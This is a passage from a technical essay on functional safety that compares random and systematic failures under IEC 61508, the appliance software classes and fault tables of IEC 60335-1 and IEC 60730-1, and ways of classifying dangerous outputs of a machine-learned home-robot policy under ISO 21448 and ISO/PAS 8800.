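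These are good arguments for counting failures in equipment already in use. They are weaker for a new design, which has no failure record of its own. A single total also doesn't show whether one correctable mistake caused half the failures.

People also disagree about how to apply the categories. exida's *random vs. systematic* describes a survey in which 54 people classified sixteen failures as random, systematic or due to the end of a part's life. They didn't agree unanimously on any of the sixteen, but a single dissenter was enough to prevent unanimity, so this doesn't show how much they disagreed.

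History may explain some of the confusion. According to the same article, a committee member explained in 1989 that good procedures would greatly reduce systematic failures, and that "random" meant the failures that remained. By that definition, a bug that survived careful review would count as random, which IEC 61508 rules out.

exida's *random versus systematic faults* recommends recording every failure in the field as random until someone proves otherwise. It gives the example of a well-trained technician who follows a correct procedure but miscalibrates a sensor, perhaps from tiredness. exida would call this random because nothing was wrong with the training, the procedure or the paperwork. It admits, though, that requiring a second person to check the work might have prevented the error, which would make it systematic.

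Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?* questions that default, since a systematic fault can be worse because every unit of the model may have it. The article then argues in the opposite direction from exida. When the company investigates a chip that failed "randomly", it may find that a wider metal track would have survived. A designer could have made the track wider, so the failure starts to look systematic. If this reasoning applied everywhere, hardly any failures would count as random.

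The definition offers a way to resist this. Widening a track usually makes it last longer, but it can still fail, so the change lowers the failure rate without eliminating the cause. Correcting the oven's wrong sign eliminates that fault completely. But many design changes fall in between, and Analog Devices asks whether "random" sometimes just means that the fix would be unacceptably expensive.

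### Three hard cases

A capacitor supplier changes its process, and 10,000 ovens out of a million get parts that fail at 5,000 FIT instead of the usual 5. In a year the 10,000 ovens suffer about 438 capacitor failures, and the other 990,000 about 43. Each bad capacitor degrades physically and fails at an unpredictable time, which fits the definition of a random hardware failure. But the excess has one cause, which the supplier can remove by changing its process, and that fits the definition of a systematic failure. The standard requires a single category, although these failures fit both. Schäbe's account of weak points describes them better, as the result of a systematic manufacturing fault that has introduced an additional random way to fail.

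When someone switches on a vacuum cleaner, a voltage spike in the mains can flip a bit in the oven's memory. The result could be identical to that of a neutron strike, which the standards treat as random. Yet the tables that Reeve reproduces list protection against electrical interference among the measures against systematic failures, and make it mandatory at all four levels. This makes some sense, because a laboratory can send the same spike into ten new ovens, and if they all malfunction, the design needs a better filter.

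A fault is hard to classify when the disturbance is close to the limit of what the design should withstand. Thomas imagines a device rated for about 66 °C in a place that is normally near 38 °C. One day the temperature reaches 63 °C and the device fails. One could call the failure random, because the device was within its rating, or systematic, because the specification left too little margin.

A timing bug can look more random than either of these cases. Suppose the oven's processor handles eight bits at a time and reads the temperature in two steps, the high byte first. The number 255 has a high byte of 0 and a low byte of 255, while 256 has a high byte of 1 and a low byte of 0. If a new measurement changes 255 to 256 between the two steps, the program combines the old high byte with the new low byte and gets 0 °C. It then starts a ten-minute preheat at full power, as it would for a cold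 oven.

If the program reads the temperature five times a second and the gap between the steps lasts two microseconds, the change has a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling in the gap. An oven that cooks at 250 °C might drift up past 256 °C a thousand times a year. A laboratory with a hundred such ovens would then have about one failure a year, and a million ovens would have about 10,000 a year. A technician who examined one of the ovens that failed would find nothing wrong and, under exida's rule, would record a random failure.

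Under IEC 61508 this failure is systematic, because an engineer who pauses the processor between the two steps and changes the number will get 0 °C every time. Failing to reproduce a fault is poor evidence that it is random, because the tester may not have reproduced the timing. Once someone understands the bug, its failure rate is easier to calculate than the capacitor's. But the programmer can eliminate the failure by blocking new measurements until both bytes are read.

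### Different remedies

Thomas cares less about the label than about whether someone can feasibly remove the cause and prevent it elsewhere. Analog Devices similarly concludes that the boundary may be a bit academic, since IEC 61508 provides measures for both kinds of failure. But the measures differ greatly, as engineers use self-tests, redundant parts and failure-rate estimates against random hardware faults and rely mainly on better specifications, reviews, testing and control over later changes against systematic ones.

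The manufacturer with the bad capacitors needs both. Self-tests may shut down an individual oven when its capacitor fails, but failures will continue until the manufacturer replaces the suspect parts and the supplier corrects its process. Some checks during operation also help against systematic faults. Reeve's tables include monitoring of the program's sequence, which can detect when interference has made a processor run instructions out of order. It would not detect the wrong comparison sign, because that program runs in the sequence its developers intended.

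## What the appliance software classes ask for against each kind of fault

For protective software, the appliance standards list faults in the electronics that a control must detect while it is running, and they set development rules meant to keep mistakes out of the program. The software classes mainly determine how thorough the fault detection has to be.

### Two definitions of class B

The definitions given earlier classify control functions. Under them, a class B function prevents unsafe operation of the equipment. Microchip's *Software Classes* cites another set of definitions, from Annex H of IEC 60730-1, that classify the software itself. Under these, class B software includes code meant to "prevent hazards if a fault, other than a software fault, occurs in the appliance".

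The fault in this definition is the one the protective code responds to. In the oven, it could be a welded relay, a broken sensor or a seized fan. The fault can be random or systematic. If the designers chose a relay too small for the heater's current, the contacts will weld in oven after oven. That fault is systematic, but the definition covers it because it is not in the software. The phrase "other than a software fault" therefore excludes software faults, but not systematic faults in general.

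The phrase leaves out mistakes in programs. If an error in the thermostat code kept the heater on, the 280 °C code would still open the second relay, because it reacts to the temperature whatever the cause. But the definition of class B code doesn't include protection against such errors. It also doesn't require any further code to act if the 280 °C code itself contains a mistake.

A faulty memory cell that corrupts the program is harder to classify. Under IEC 61508 this is a hardware fault, but in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of IEC 60335-1, a footnote to the table of faults in registers, clocks and memory uses the term "software fault/error" for these faults. If the class B definition used the term that way, it would exclude the faults that class B self-tests look for. The sensible reading is that the definition describes the dangers the code guards against, while the table lists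 faults in the control that must not disable the code.

In the same definitions, Class C software includes code meant to prevent hazards "without the use of other protective devices". This definition makes no exception for software faults.

Microchip also gives the definitions that sort functions into classes, and these don't mention faults. A function that prevents unsafe operation could be guarding against a welded relay, a programming error or a program that works as designed. The current edition of IEC 60730-1, published in 2022, has a clause on "classes of control functions". The exception for software faults is therefore a poor guide to the current standard, although it still appears in a chip maker's documentation.

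### When software needs class C

In February 2007, IEC issued an interpretation sheet on clause 22.46 of the appliance standard, then in its fourth edition, that gave a rule for choosing the software class. Software had to be class B if its failure would create a hazard only when the appliance also had another fault, and class C if its failure alone would create a hazard. Class A was for functional software.

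The oven's 280 °C code is class B under this rule. If that code stops working, the thermostat still holds the oven at 200 °C, and a fire requires a second fault, such as a welded relay. A cheaper oven might have only one sensor, one relay, and one program that both regulates the temperature and enforces the limit. If that program hangs while the relay is closed, the oven overheats without any other fault, so the program would have to be class C. A robot policy that is the only thing keeping boiling water away from a child would also have to be class C, if the policy counts as protective software.

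The rule applies to any failure of the software, whether the cause is a stuck register or a programming mistake. It accepts the lower class where a hazard needs two faults, presumably because two independent faults rarely coincide. Suppose that in any year the first relay welds in one oven out of 1,000, and that a hardware fault has disabled the cut-out code in one oven out of 1,000. The chance of both in the same oven is

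1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

If the designers set the limit at 380 °C by mistake, however, the protection is inadequate in every oven. Any welded relay can then start a fire, and the chance of a fire is 1 in 1,000. The rule still puts this code in class B because the hazard requires a second fault. The reasoning behind the lower class works for faults that arise independently, but a design mistake is present from the start.

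### The two tables of faults

IEC 60730-1 lists faults and accepted measures in one table, Table H.2 in the 2022 edition. Annex R of IEC 60335-1 splits an earlier version of this table in two. Table R.1 contains "general" fault conditions, and Table R.2 contains "specific" ones that are harder to detect. Table R.1 corresponds to class B, since Annex R allows the same three control structures for it that Microchip's *Control Structures* lists for class B. Table R.2 corresponds to class C.

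Some of the terms in the tables need explaining:

- A DC fault is a stuck bit or a short circuit between signal lines.
- The program counter holds the address of the next instruction. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor break off to deal with something else.
- Time-slot monitoring checks that the program reaches certain points at the right times, and logical monitoring checks that it reaches them in the right order.
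- A plausibility check asks whether a value makes sense, for instance whether a kitchen oven could really be at 900 °C.

The summary below is based on the Bureau of Indian Standards edition. Where it lists several measures for a part, the manufacturer usually needs only one.

| Part | Fault in Table R.1 | Accepted measures | What Table R.2 adds or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | Stuck bit | Functional test, periodic pattern test or parity bit | DC faults; stronger memory tests or codes, duplicate memory, or comparison of two processors |
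| Instruction decoding | Not listed | None | Wrong decoding or execution; self-test of the instructions, built-in error detection, or comparison of two processors |
| Program counter | Stuck bit | Functional test, periodic self-test, time-slot monitoring or logical monitoring | DC faults; time-slot and logical monitoring together, built-in error detection, or comparison of two channels |
| Processor's address and data lines | Not listed | None | DC faults; test patterns, redundant lines, parity, or comparison of two processors |
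| Interrupts | None, or too many | Functional test or time-slot monitoring | The same for interrupts from different sources; time-slot and logical monitoring together, or comparison of two channels |
| Clock | Wrong frequency | Frequency or time-slot monitoring | Same fault; comparison of two channels is a further option |
| Permanent memory | Any single wrong bit | Checksum or parity bit | 99.6% of all errors in the stored information; cyclic redundancy check, duplicate memory, stronger codes, or comparison of two processors |
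| Working memory | DC fault | Periodic pattern test or parity bit | Cells that disturb one another; stronger memory tests or codes, duplicate memory, or comparison of two processors |
| Memory addressing | Stuck bit | Parity bit that also covers the address | DC faults; test patterns, cyclic redundancy check, redundant lines, or comparison of two processors |
| Internal data path | Stuck bit or wrong address | Parity bit, covering the address where relevant | DC faults and several addresses selected at once; stronger codes, test patterns, or comparison of two processors |
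| External communication | Up to three changed bits, wrong address, wrong time or wrong order | Redundancy checks, repeated transmission or protocol test; time-slot monitoring or scheduled transmission for timing | Up to four changed bits; longer redundancy checks, duplicate data, or comparison of two channels |
| Inputs and outputs | Component faults from clause 19.11.2, or the wrong input selected | Plausibility check | Same faults; comparison of inputs, verification of outputs, test patterns, or comparison of two processors |
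| Monitors and comparators | Not listed | None | Any output outside their specification; tests of the monitor, or a second monitor |
| Custom chips | Any output outside their specification | Periodic self-test | Self-test with monitoring, comparison of two different channels, or other means of recognising errors |

The memory rows change much more between the tables than the clock row, which hardly changes. Under Table R.1, a manufacturer can protect the oven's constants by adding them up and storing the total, because this detects any single wrong bit. But if the bit worth 512 flips from 0 to 1 in the temperature limit and from 1 to 0 in another constant, the limit becomes 792 °C and the total stays the same, so the check misses the error. Table R.2 requires a method that detects at least 99.6% of all errors, which in practice means a cyclic redundancy check (the remainder method described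 earlier) or something stronger.

Table R.2 also includes faults in which writing to one memory cell changes another. A test that checks each cell separately can miss these. One accepted test, walkpat, inverts a single cell, inspects the rest of the memory, and repeats this for every cell. A chip with two kilobytes of working memory has 16,384 cells, so one round of inspections takes about 34 million byte reads (16,384 × 2,048). The number of reads grows with the square of the memory size, so this test suits a joint controller much better than a computer holding billions of weights.

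Only Table R.2 covers the parts that do the checking, so under Table R.1 a comparator could be stuck on "equal" and no row would require the fault to be detected.

### One channel or two

In these standards, a channel is roughly one microcontroller with its program. For Table R.1, the control can have one channel that tests itself before or during operation, or two independent channels whose results it doesn't compare. For Table R.2, it needs either one channel with both self-tests and monitoring, or two channels whose results it compares. The two channels may be identical or differ in design. Microchip notes that manufacturers tend to prefer a single channel because it costs least.

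According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, Table R.2 requires a control that uses comparison to have another way of finding the faults that comparison misses, such as periodic self-tests. If the control keeps two copies of its data on one memory chip, it must store them in different formats. The oven might store 280 once as it is and once with every bit inverted, so that a fault that set both copies to all zeros would show up as a mismatch.

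According to Intertek, a class B control must tolerate a single fault, while a class C control must also tolerate "second order" faults, roughly meaning a further fault that occurs on top of the first. IEC's *Automatic electrical controls for household and similar use*, the catalogue entry for an earlier edition of IEC 60730-1, already lists a "first and second fault approach" among that edition's new requirements.

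Annex R also requires the control to detect a fault before the appliance stops complying with clause 19, which covers abnormal operation. If the oven heats up by 15 °C a minute and the cabinet is safe until the oven reaches 340 °C, the control has four minutes after the oven passes 280 °C. A robot arm moving at 1.5 metres a second reaches a child 30 centimetres away in 0.2 seconds. If the same rule applied to the arm, the checksum over seven gigabytes of weights would alone take too long, at 0.7 seconds.

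### Rules for developing the software

The same development rules in Annex R apply to software for either table. The annex describes them as measures "to avoid systematic faults in the software", extracted and adapted from the software part of IEC 61508. IEC 60730-1 also includes techniques from IEC 61508, and its 2022 edition illustrates the development process with a V-model. Developers work down one side of the V, from the specification through the architecture and modules to the code, then up the other side, checking each level of the program against the matching level of the design.

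Annex R requires the specification to describe each safety-related function and its response time, the interfaces with hardware and other software, and the compiler settings. The architecture divides the program into modules. The suggested techniques include coding standards, which typically restrict practices that make a program hard to follow, such as unconditional jumps. The developers then check the code against the module specification by static analysis, which examines the program without running it. Finally, they validate the software by simulating normal inputs, expected events and conditions in which the control has to act.

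The rules require tests, but whether the tests find a fault depends on which cases the testers think of. For the oven with the wrong comparison sign, the specification calls for the relay to open when the higher of two readings exceeds 280 °C. A reviewer comparing the code with the specification may notice the "<". Validation may also find the fault, but only if a tester enters two different readings, such as 300 and 230 °C. A tester who sets both sensors to 279, then 280, then 281 °C will see the correct response every time.

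A limit wrongly specified as 380 °C would pass all of this, because the program matches its specification. Intertek notes that IEC 60730-1 doesn't explicitly require a hazard or risk assessment, although the standard for the end product may. The tests most likely to find this mistake are the abnormal operation tests elsewhere in IEC 60335-1, where a laboratory can disable the thermostat and measure how hot the surroundings become.

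The manufacturer must also identify every version of the software. To change even one character, someone must write a request that gives the reason and the hazards the change may affect, analyse the impact on safety, specify the tests, and document all of it. Assessors check compliance mainly by inspecting documents and source code and by running simulations. All of this happens at the manufacturer or in a laboratory, so none of it detects faults in an oven once it is in a kitchen.

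Intertek's *Examining the Gaps between Software Evaluation and True Functional Safety* (2026) criticises product standards that let manufacturers use the software part of IEC 61508 by itself, because that part's development rules don't require an evaluator to consider random hardware errors. It considers IEC 60730-1 a better choice for a software-only evaluation, since the standard's table requires the software to check for stuck bits, memory errors and timing errors. The article warns, however, that the table doesn't cover every hardware failure. For example, a shorted logic gate outside the microcontroller could disable a protective circuit without any visible sign.

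### Changes between editions

It is not clear when the terms class B and class C disappeared from IEC 60335-1. The foreword to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition lists their deletion and a "revamped" Annex R, but these are changes from India's previous version, from 2008. IEC's list of changes from the fifth edition to the sixth, published in 2020, doesn't include the deletion, so it probably happened earlier.

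The changes to Annex R that IEC lists for 2020 mostly concern communication. A new Annex U covers appliances that communicate over public networks. It requires manufacturers to keep the communication software in separate modules, and to verify that an update is uncorrupted and compatible before the appliance installs it. It also states that safe operation "shall not depend on remote communication". If a laboratory is in doubt, it cuts the connection and repeats the relevant tests. A home robot that ran its policy in a distant data centre would therefore have to stay safe if the connection dropped.

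The 2022 edition of IEC 60730-1 kept the standard's software classes. According to IEC, the edition moved general requirements for electronics into the main text, leaving Annex H to cover only functional safety. CENELEC adopted it as a European standard in 2024 and gave national bodies until April 2025 to adopt it too, but set no date for withdrawing conflicting standards.

IEC's *Amendment 1* (2025) to the appliance standard adds the terms safety-related software, which implements safety functions, and non-safety-related software, which is "used for functional purposes". It also adds partitioning, which means splitting a program into modules with different functions and defined interfaces. If safety and non-safety modules share a chip, partitioning helps to prevent one from corrupting the other's memory or accidentally running its code. Separate microprocessors can provide the same protection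 physically. SIQ's *Issued Amendment IEC 60335-1:2020/A1:2025* (2026), a notice from a certification company, says this protects critical safety functions from errors in other components.

The amendment also extends Table R.1 to some appliances with a door or shutter that shields the user from harmful light. If the appliance relies on a programmable circuit to keep the user safe when the door or shutter is open, its software must now include the measures in that table.

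BSI's *BS EN IEC 60730-1/AMD1/FRAG4 Automatic electrical controls* (2025), the catalogue entry for a British draft, shows that the proposed "class Ae" was already in preparation on 10 January 2025. The name suggests a variant of class A, which covers functions that nobody relies on for safety, but the name alone is weak evidence. In May 2026, IEC published a standard for controls that respond to a change of position, such as those in some electric pressure cookers. That standard still builds on the 2022 edition and has the same table of faults.

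### Measures that also catch design errors

The classes differ almost entirely in their requirements for hardware faults. Table R.2 assumes worse defects in the chip than Table R.1 and requires stronger ways of finding them, while the development rules stay the same. The claim that the classes mainly target random faults is therefore largely right about the difference between classes and the checks in the running product. It is wrong about the full set of requirements, because software in either class must also follow development rules that deal only with systematic faults. Intertek likewise describes the software evaluation as a combination of preventing systematic errors and detecting random ones.

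Some of the checks also catch design errors, since they don't depend on what caused the problem. A watchdog timer, a common form of time-slot monitoring, restarts a processor that fails to signal it on time. It does this whether a stuck program counter or a programming error has put the processor in an endless loop.

Plausibility checks can catch the effects of some software bugs. In the oven with the timing bug, the program sometimes combined halves of two readings and got 0 °C when the oven was at 256 °C. An oven cannot cool by more than 250 degrees in a fifth of a second, so a check on the rate of change would reject the reading. In the oven with the wrong sign, a rule that the front and back sensors must agree within 50 °C would shut the heater off when they read 300 °C and 230 °C. Neither check removes the bug, and each works only because somebody thought of a limit that the faulty code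 violates.

Table R.1 lists plausibility checks as an acceptable measure for inputs and outputs. A note in Annex R recommends them for other parts of the program, along with range checks and checks for division by zero, as defensive programming. Table R.2 does not include plausibility checks among its measures for inputs. A manufacturer could meet that table's requirement for inputs by comparing two processors. If both ran the program with the timing bug and took the same readings at the same moment, both could get 0 °C, and the comparison would not detect the error.

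Annex R also requires the specification to describe the functions that detect and manage "software or hardware faults", including the software faults that the application must control. The annex lists hardware faults and measures in detail but has no such list for software, so developers have to decide which of their own possible mistakes to guard against.

Partitioning limits the damage from a mistake in another part of the program. If the code for the oven's display writes past the end of its own memory, it could overwrite the 280 °C limit. With memory protection between the modules, the processor would block the write. The display would still have a bug, but the cut-out would work. Partitioning doesn't help if the mistake is in the cut-out code itself.

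Two channels of different design offer some protection even then, because separate teams may not make the same mistake. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition allows this arrangement for Table R.2, but it also allows two identical channels, or a single channel with self-tests and monitoring, so a manufacturer can meet the stricter table without writing the program twice.

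## Which kind of fault a dangerous but faithful output is

Suppose a home robot with working hardware swings a kettle of boiling water past a child's face. This behavior is not in the appliance standards' tables of hardware faults, and engineers disagree about whether it is a software mistake. Some call such an output systematic, some treat it as random, the car industry has created a separate category for it, and one can also argue that nothing failed.

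### A systematic fault

The swing can be called systematic because it matches the definition of a systematic failure in IEC 61508. The weights stay fixed after training, so the same input produces the same command in every robot of that model. Only a change to the weights, or to some other part of the design, will prevent the swing.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, takes this view mainly because of its implications for method. Engineers developed techniques such as fault trees for parts that fail at random and have known failure rates. Khlaaf argues that measuring a network in the same way does little to uncover the design problems behind its failures. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) starts from IEC 61508's general assumption that software faults are systematic and infers that all faults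 of a medical machine learning system would be too. The paper compares a biased dataset to an ordinary software bug, since both come from an imperfect design process, but notes that the standard isn't explicit about machine learning.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), which examines the car industry's functional safety standard, concludes that failure analysis is no different for a learned component. The faults it lists in the network's structure, the learning algorithm and the training set are new, but they can only make the component wrong more often, and most software failures already consist of a wrong output for some input.

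The best objection is that nobody can point to the defect. In the oven, the defect was a "<" where ">" belonged. For the swing, an engineer could blame the weights, the lack of recordings with children in them, or the decision to sell the robot without such recordings. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) gives the difficulty of finding the root cause of a wrong output as one reason such components need new safety concepts.

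The remedy is uncertain too. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous movement in 12 of 10,000 test scenes. The manufacturer adds 500 recordings of people steering the arm safely around children and retrains the network. Ten of the 12 scenes are now safe, but three previously safe scenes have become dangerous. The robot has improved, but it would be odd to say that the manufacturer has eliminated the cause. Ordinary bug fixes also introduce new bugs, but a programmer who changes one character can usually work out which functions depend on it, whereas retraining can change every weight at once.

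The failure is systematic even if nobody can tell which weights caused the swing. The definition requires only that a cause exists, whether or not anyone has found it. The oven's timing bug, for example, was systematic before anyone understood it. But because engineers often can't tell which weights are responsible, the label helps them less here than it does with a programming error.

### Random in effect

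Children run through kitchens at unpredictable times and in varying light. A network that never changes will therefore produce dangerous outputs at unpredictable times, just as the oven's wrong sign had a failure rate because cooks blocked the fan at random. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes the probability of failure as

P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) × Pr(x)

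Here 1_f(x) is 1 if the network's response to input x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and Pr(x), the chance of meeting x, is the only source of randomness.

Some engineers go further and say the network itself is random. *VEDLIoT* (2022), a paper on deep learning in connected devices, argues that deep learning is probabilistic, so the assumption that software has only systematic faults no longer holds. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes all machine learning models as stochastic and subject to both random and systematic errors, citing variance, the sensitivity of a trained model to small changes in its training data.

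That variance is real, but it mostly arises before the robot leaves the factory. If the manufacturer trains twice on slightly different recordings, it gets two different networks. Once it has copied one of them into every robot, training adds no more variation. The white paper is more persuasive when it proposes that the specification should state an acceptable error rate for the model, as it would for a hardware component.

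Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, show how such a rate could fit into existing calculations. IEC 61508 limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously, and they would assign part of that limit to the AI. At the lowest integrity level, a function that acts only on demand may fail at most once in ten demands. They split this 0.1 equally, with 0.05 for hardware and 0.05 for the AI.

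Their example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement, which follows a normal distribution in each group. It has a chance α of a dangerous misclassification. Because it estimates the distributions from samples, there is also a chance γ that a true value lies outside its confidence limit. They require

α + 2γ = 0.05

and suggest α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. At the highest integrity level, the whole allowance is 0.0001, so an equal split would leave the AI one dangerous error in 20,000 demands.

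This works only if the model suits the data and the training data represent real use. Braband and Schäbe illustrate the danger with four well-known sets of points that have almost identical statistics but look very different on a graph. A straight line fits one set properly, while another follows a curve. They call their own example academic because it assumes the true model is known. As a research challenge, they ask for a safety argument for a system that sorts points on a plane into two groups when the true model is unknown. Each point has only two coordinates, whereas a robot's camera image has hundreds of thousands of pixels.

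A low error rate in tests may also be partly luck. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) therefore proposes using a probabilistic upper bound on the error rate for new inputs instead of the measured rate. But Delseny and colleagues warn that most older bounds calculated from training data are too loose to explain why deep networks work. A separate test set gives a tighter bound, provided its samples are independent.

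### Twelve pictures of one sign

Pai's worked example shows how much independence matters. A camera on a taxiing aircraft films the ground ahead, and a network looks for "No Entry" signs so the system can warn the crew. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ (one in 5,000) per taxi operation.

The system considers twelve images at a time. At least six detections confirm a sign, and seven or more misses reject it. Pai requires the network to miss the sign in at most 10% of images, and treats each image as an independent trial:

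P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(12−i), for i = 7 to 12

This comes to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one missed sign in 20,000, which is four times better than the target. The calculation is the same as for twelve identical hardware parts of which at least six must work. Pai models the misses as random failures but acknowledges that the network is deterministic and that its response to a given image is always right or always wrong.

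Consecutive images are far from independent. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres a second, the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second. If the network must detect the sign from 85 metres away, these figures leave about 1.2 seconds for the twelve images, which therefore show the same sign in nearly the same light. If low sun makes the network miss the sign in one image, it will probably miss it in the next.

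In the extreme case, all twelve responses agree, and the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target. In a milder case, suppose the sun dazzles the camera on one approach in 100, and the network then misses the sign in 90% of images. On the other 99 approaches it misses the sign in about 9.2% of images, so the average is still 10%. But on a dazzled approach it almost always misses the sign in at least seven of the twelve images. The system therefore misses about one sign in 100, which is 50 times the target.

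Pai acknowledges that the images aren't independent, but replies that the model serves only to set requirements and that engineers must verify them with realistic, correlated images. That is a fair defence of the method, but it means that meeting the 10% requirement doesn't show that the system meets its safety target. Engineers would have to test the target directly. For 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000, they would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign. Pai also calculates that estimating the error rate per image closely enough takes 26,393 independent samples, and twelve images from one approach can't count as twelve independent samples.

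The kettle robot has the same problem on a shorter timescale. It issues fifty commands a second, so it may receive almost the same image of the child fifty times before the child has moved far. A failure rate per command would therefore be a poor measure of danger, and the manufacturer should count encounters with children instead.

Even then, the figure depends on which encounters it includes. Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs for a complex system such as a self-driving car, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. The true rate could be many times the average in a home with three toddlers and a dim kitchen.

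### A category of its own

The car industry had a similar problem before it turned to trained networks. A braking system can work exactly as designed and still fail to recognise a pedestrian in dark clothes at night. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, deals with hazards like this. It attributes them to functional insufficiencies, either in the specification or in how well the electronics perform.

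ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), extends the idea to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which has less formal standing than a full standard. Its scope lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. According to its introduction, it adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctioning behaviour and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies.

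The two kinds of work can be quite separate. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that recognises road signs. Hawkins covers errors due to insufficiencies and assumes that somebody else deals with hardware failures and with systematic faults in the computer that runs the network. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) divides the work similarly for a network that estimates a battery's charge, applying ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI model and ISO 26262 to the components that contain no AI.

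Burton's causal model explains how an insufficiency leads to harm. It adapts the chain of fault, error and failure from Avižienis and colleagues:

limits in the data or network design → insufficiency → triggering input → wrong output → unsafe action

In the kettle case, the chain might begin with recordings that contain no children. Training then produces a network that responds poorly to small people moving fast, which is the insufficiency. The insufficiency may do no harm for months. Then a child runs in with a bright window behind them, and this input triggers the wrong output, a command to swing the arm. Burton counts this as a safety-related failure only if the processing after the network doesn't compensate and the system can act unsafely as a result.

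In this model, engineers can intervene at several points. They can add recordings to remove the cause, or test the network to find which inputs trigger the problem. While the robot is running, they can suppress outputs for unfamiliar images or check whether a command is plausible. Burton leaves hardware and software faults in the computer to IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, although these faults can also lead to a wrong output. Burton concentrates on networks that learn from labelled examples, and expects the paper's principles to carry over to learning by trial and error.

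The main objection is that the new category overlaps with the old one. The oven limit wrongly set at 380 °C is a systematic fault, and it also looks like an insufficiency of specification. Even the British use case refers to "classic systematic faults", which leaves room for insufficiencies to be newer systematic faults. The new category seems to be distinguished more by the methods engineers need than by the kind of cause.

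The method also requires someone to have set acceptable error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already derived these rates from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, and says they have not done so for level 3 driving, in which the car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. To use the method for a home robot, someone would first have to decide how often its arm may come dangerously close to a child.

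ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026, so both may change.

### No failure at all

If a failure means breaking a requirement, and no written requirement covers where the arm may move when a child is near, then the swing wasn't a failure. This position follows easily from how engineers write requirements for learned components. In Hawkins's example, a network must detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, so a miss in a single frame doesn't break the requirement. If the 95% is an average over many signs, the network could even miss one sign in twenty in every frame and still comply.

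This argument is reasonable for a harmless miss, but it doesn't extend to a dangerous movement. A car receives many frames of the same sign, so missing it in one frame may have no effect, and Burton wouldn't call that a safety-related failure either. But Khlaaf criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe because it does what they intended, when safety engineering also covers the harm a system can do while meeting its specification. Pai counts errors in requirements as a cause of failure, as do Avižienis and colleagues.

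The argument would also excuse too much. According to Burton, nobody can specify the correct output for every input except in the most trivial uses of machine learning. Most of a policy's possible movements will therefore never appear in a written requirement. Burton's alternative is to write constraints on behaviour, in the form

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)) for every input i

A is the set of assumptions about the input, M(i) is the system's output and G is the guarantee the output must satisfy. For the robot, A might be that the kitchen is reasonably well lit, and G that the kettle stays at least 50 centimetres from any person. The swing would break that guarantee even though no document prescribes the arm's path.

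### Six cases

The four answers differ more over some dangerous outputs than over others. In the first case below, the output isn't faithful, because radiation has changed a weight. In the second, the manufacturer compresses the weights to eight bits for a smaller computer but uses the wrong scale for one layer. The manufacturer then calculates the checksum from the damaged weights, so the checksum matches.

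The policy in the fourth case chooses at random among several movements, with probabilities that the network assigns. In the last case, someone says "give her the kettle" when a woman and a small girl are both in the room, and the robot turns to the girl.

| Case | Systematic? | Random in effect? | An insufficiency? | No failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation flips a bit in a weight | No, this robot now differs from its design | Yes, but it belongs in the hardware allowance | No, it is a random hardware error | No, the memory holds a wrong value |
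| The manufacturer compresses the weights wrongly | Yes, every robot has the same mistake | A rate shows only how often the mistake matters | No, unless the loss of accuracy was a deliberate compromise | No, if the product had to match the network that passed the tests |
| The policy misperceives a child | Yes, the same image misleads every robot | Yes, if the manufacturer counts encounters | Yes | Only if the requirement tolerates such misses |
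| An unlucky draw selects a dangerous movement | Yes, because the design allows the movement, though the same image may not reproduce it | Yes, and here the computer itself adds randomness | Yes, if the network gives the movement too high a probability | Only if the requirement is a rate |
| Grease on the lens blurs the image | Yes, if the designers should have planned for grease | Yes, but the rate varies between kitchens | Yes, and the grease is the trigger | Arguable, if the manual tells owners to clean the lens |
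| The robot misreads an ambiguous instruction | Yes, if the design should have made the robot ask | Weakly, since the rate depends on how people talk | Yes, probably of the specification | Arguable, since the robot followed one reading of the words |

In both the example of the wrongly compressed weights and that of the misperceived child, the computer faithfully uses the weights in its memory. But the compressed weights differ from the network the developers tested, so an engineer can compare the two and find the mistake. Hawkins lists a requirement in ISO/PAS 8800 to identify differences between the development environment and the computer in the product, and to assess their effect on safety. In the example of the misperceived child, the engineer has no better version of the weights to compare with.

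The unlucky draw is the hardest case to classify as a systematic fault. Suppose the policy chooses a movement twice a second and gives a dangerous swing a probability of 1 in 10,000 each time. If a child is within the robot's reach for three seconds, the policy makes six draws, so the chance of a dangerous swing is about 6 in 10,000. If the robot uses fresh random numbers each time, the draws are independent given the image, unlike the twelve pictures of the sign. Yet an engineer who has logged the random numbers can reproduce the swing exactly. The manufacturer can also remove the unlucky draw by making the policy always take its most probable movement, though that movement might be dangerous for some other image.

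How to classify the dirty lens fault depends on where the designers draw the boundary of the system. Hawkins describes a step before the network that can reject images for poor light, noise or detectable camera damage. The vehicle can then enter a safe state. If the robot had a similar check for blur, the grease on the lens would make it stop instead of swinging the kettle.

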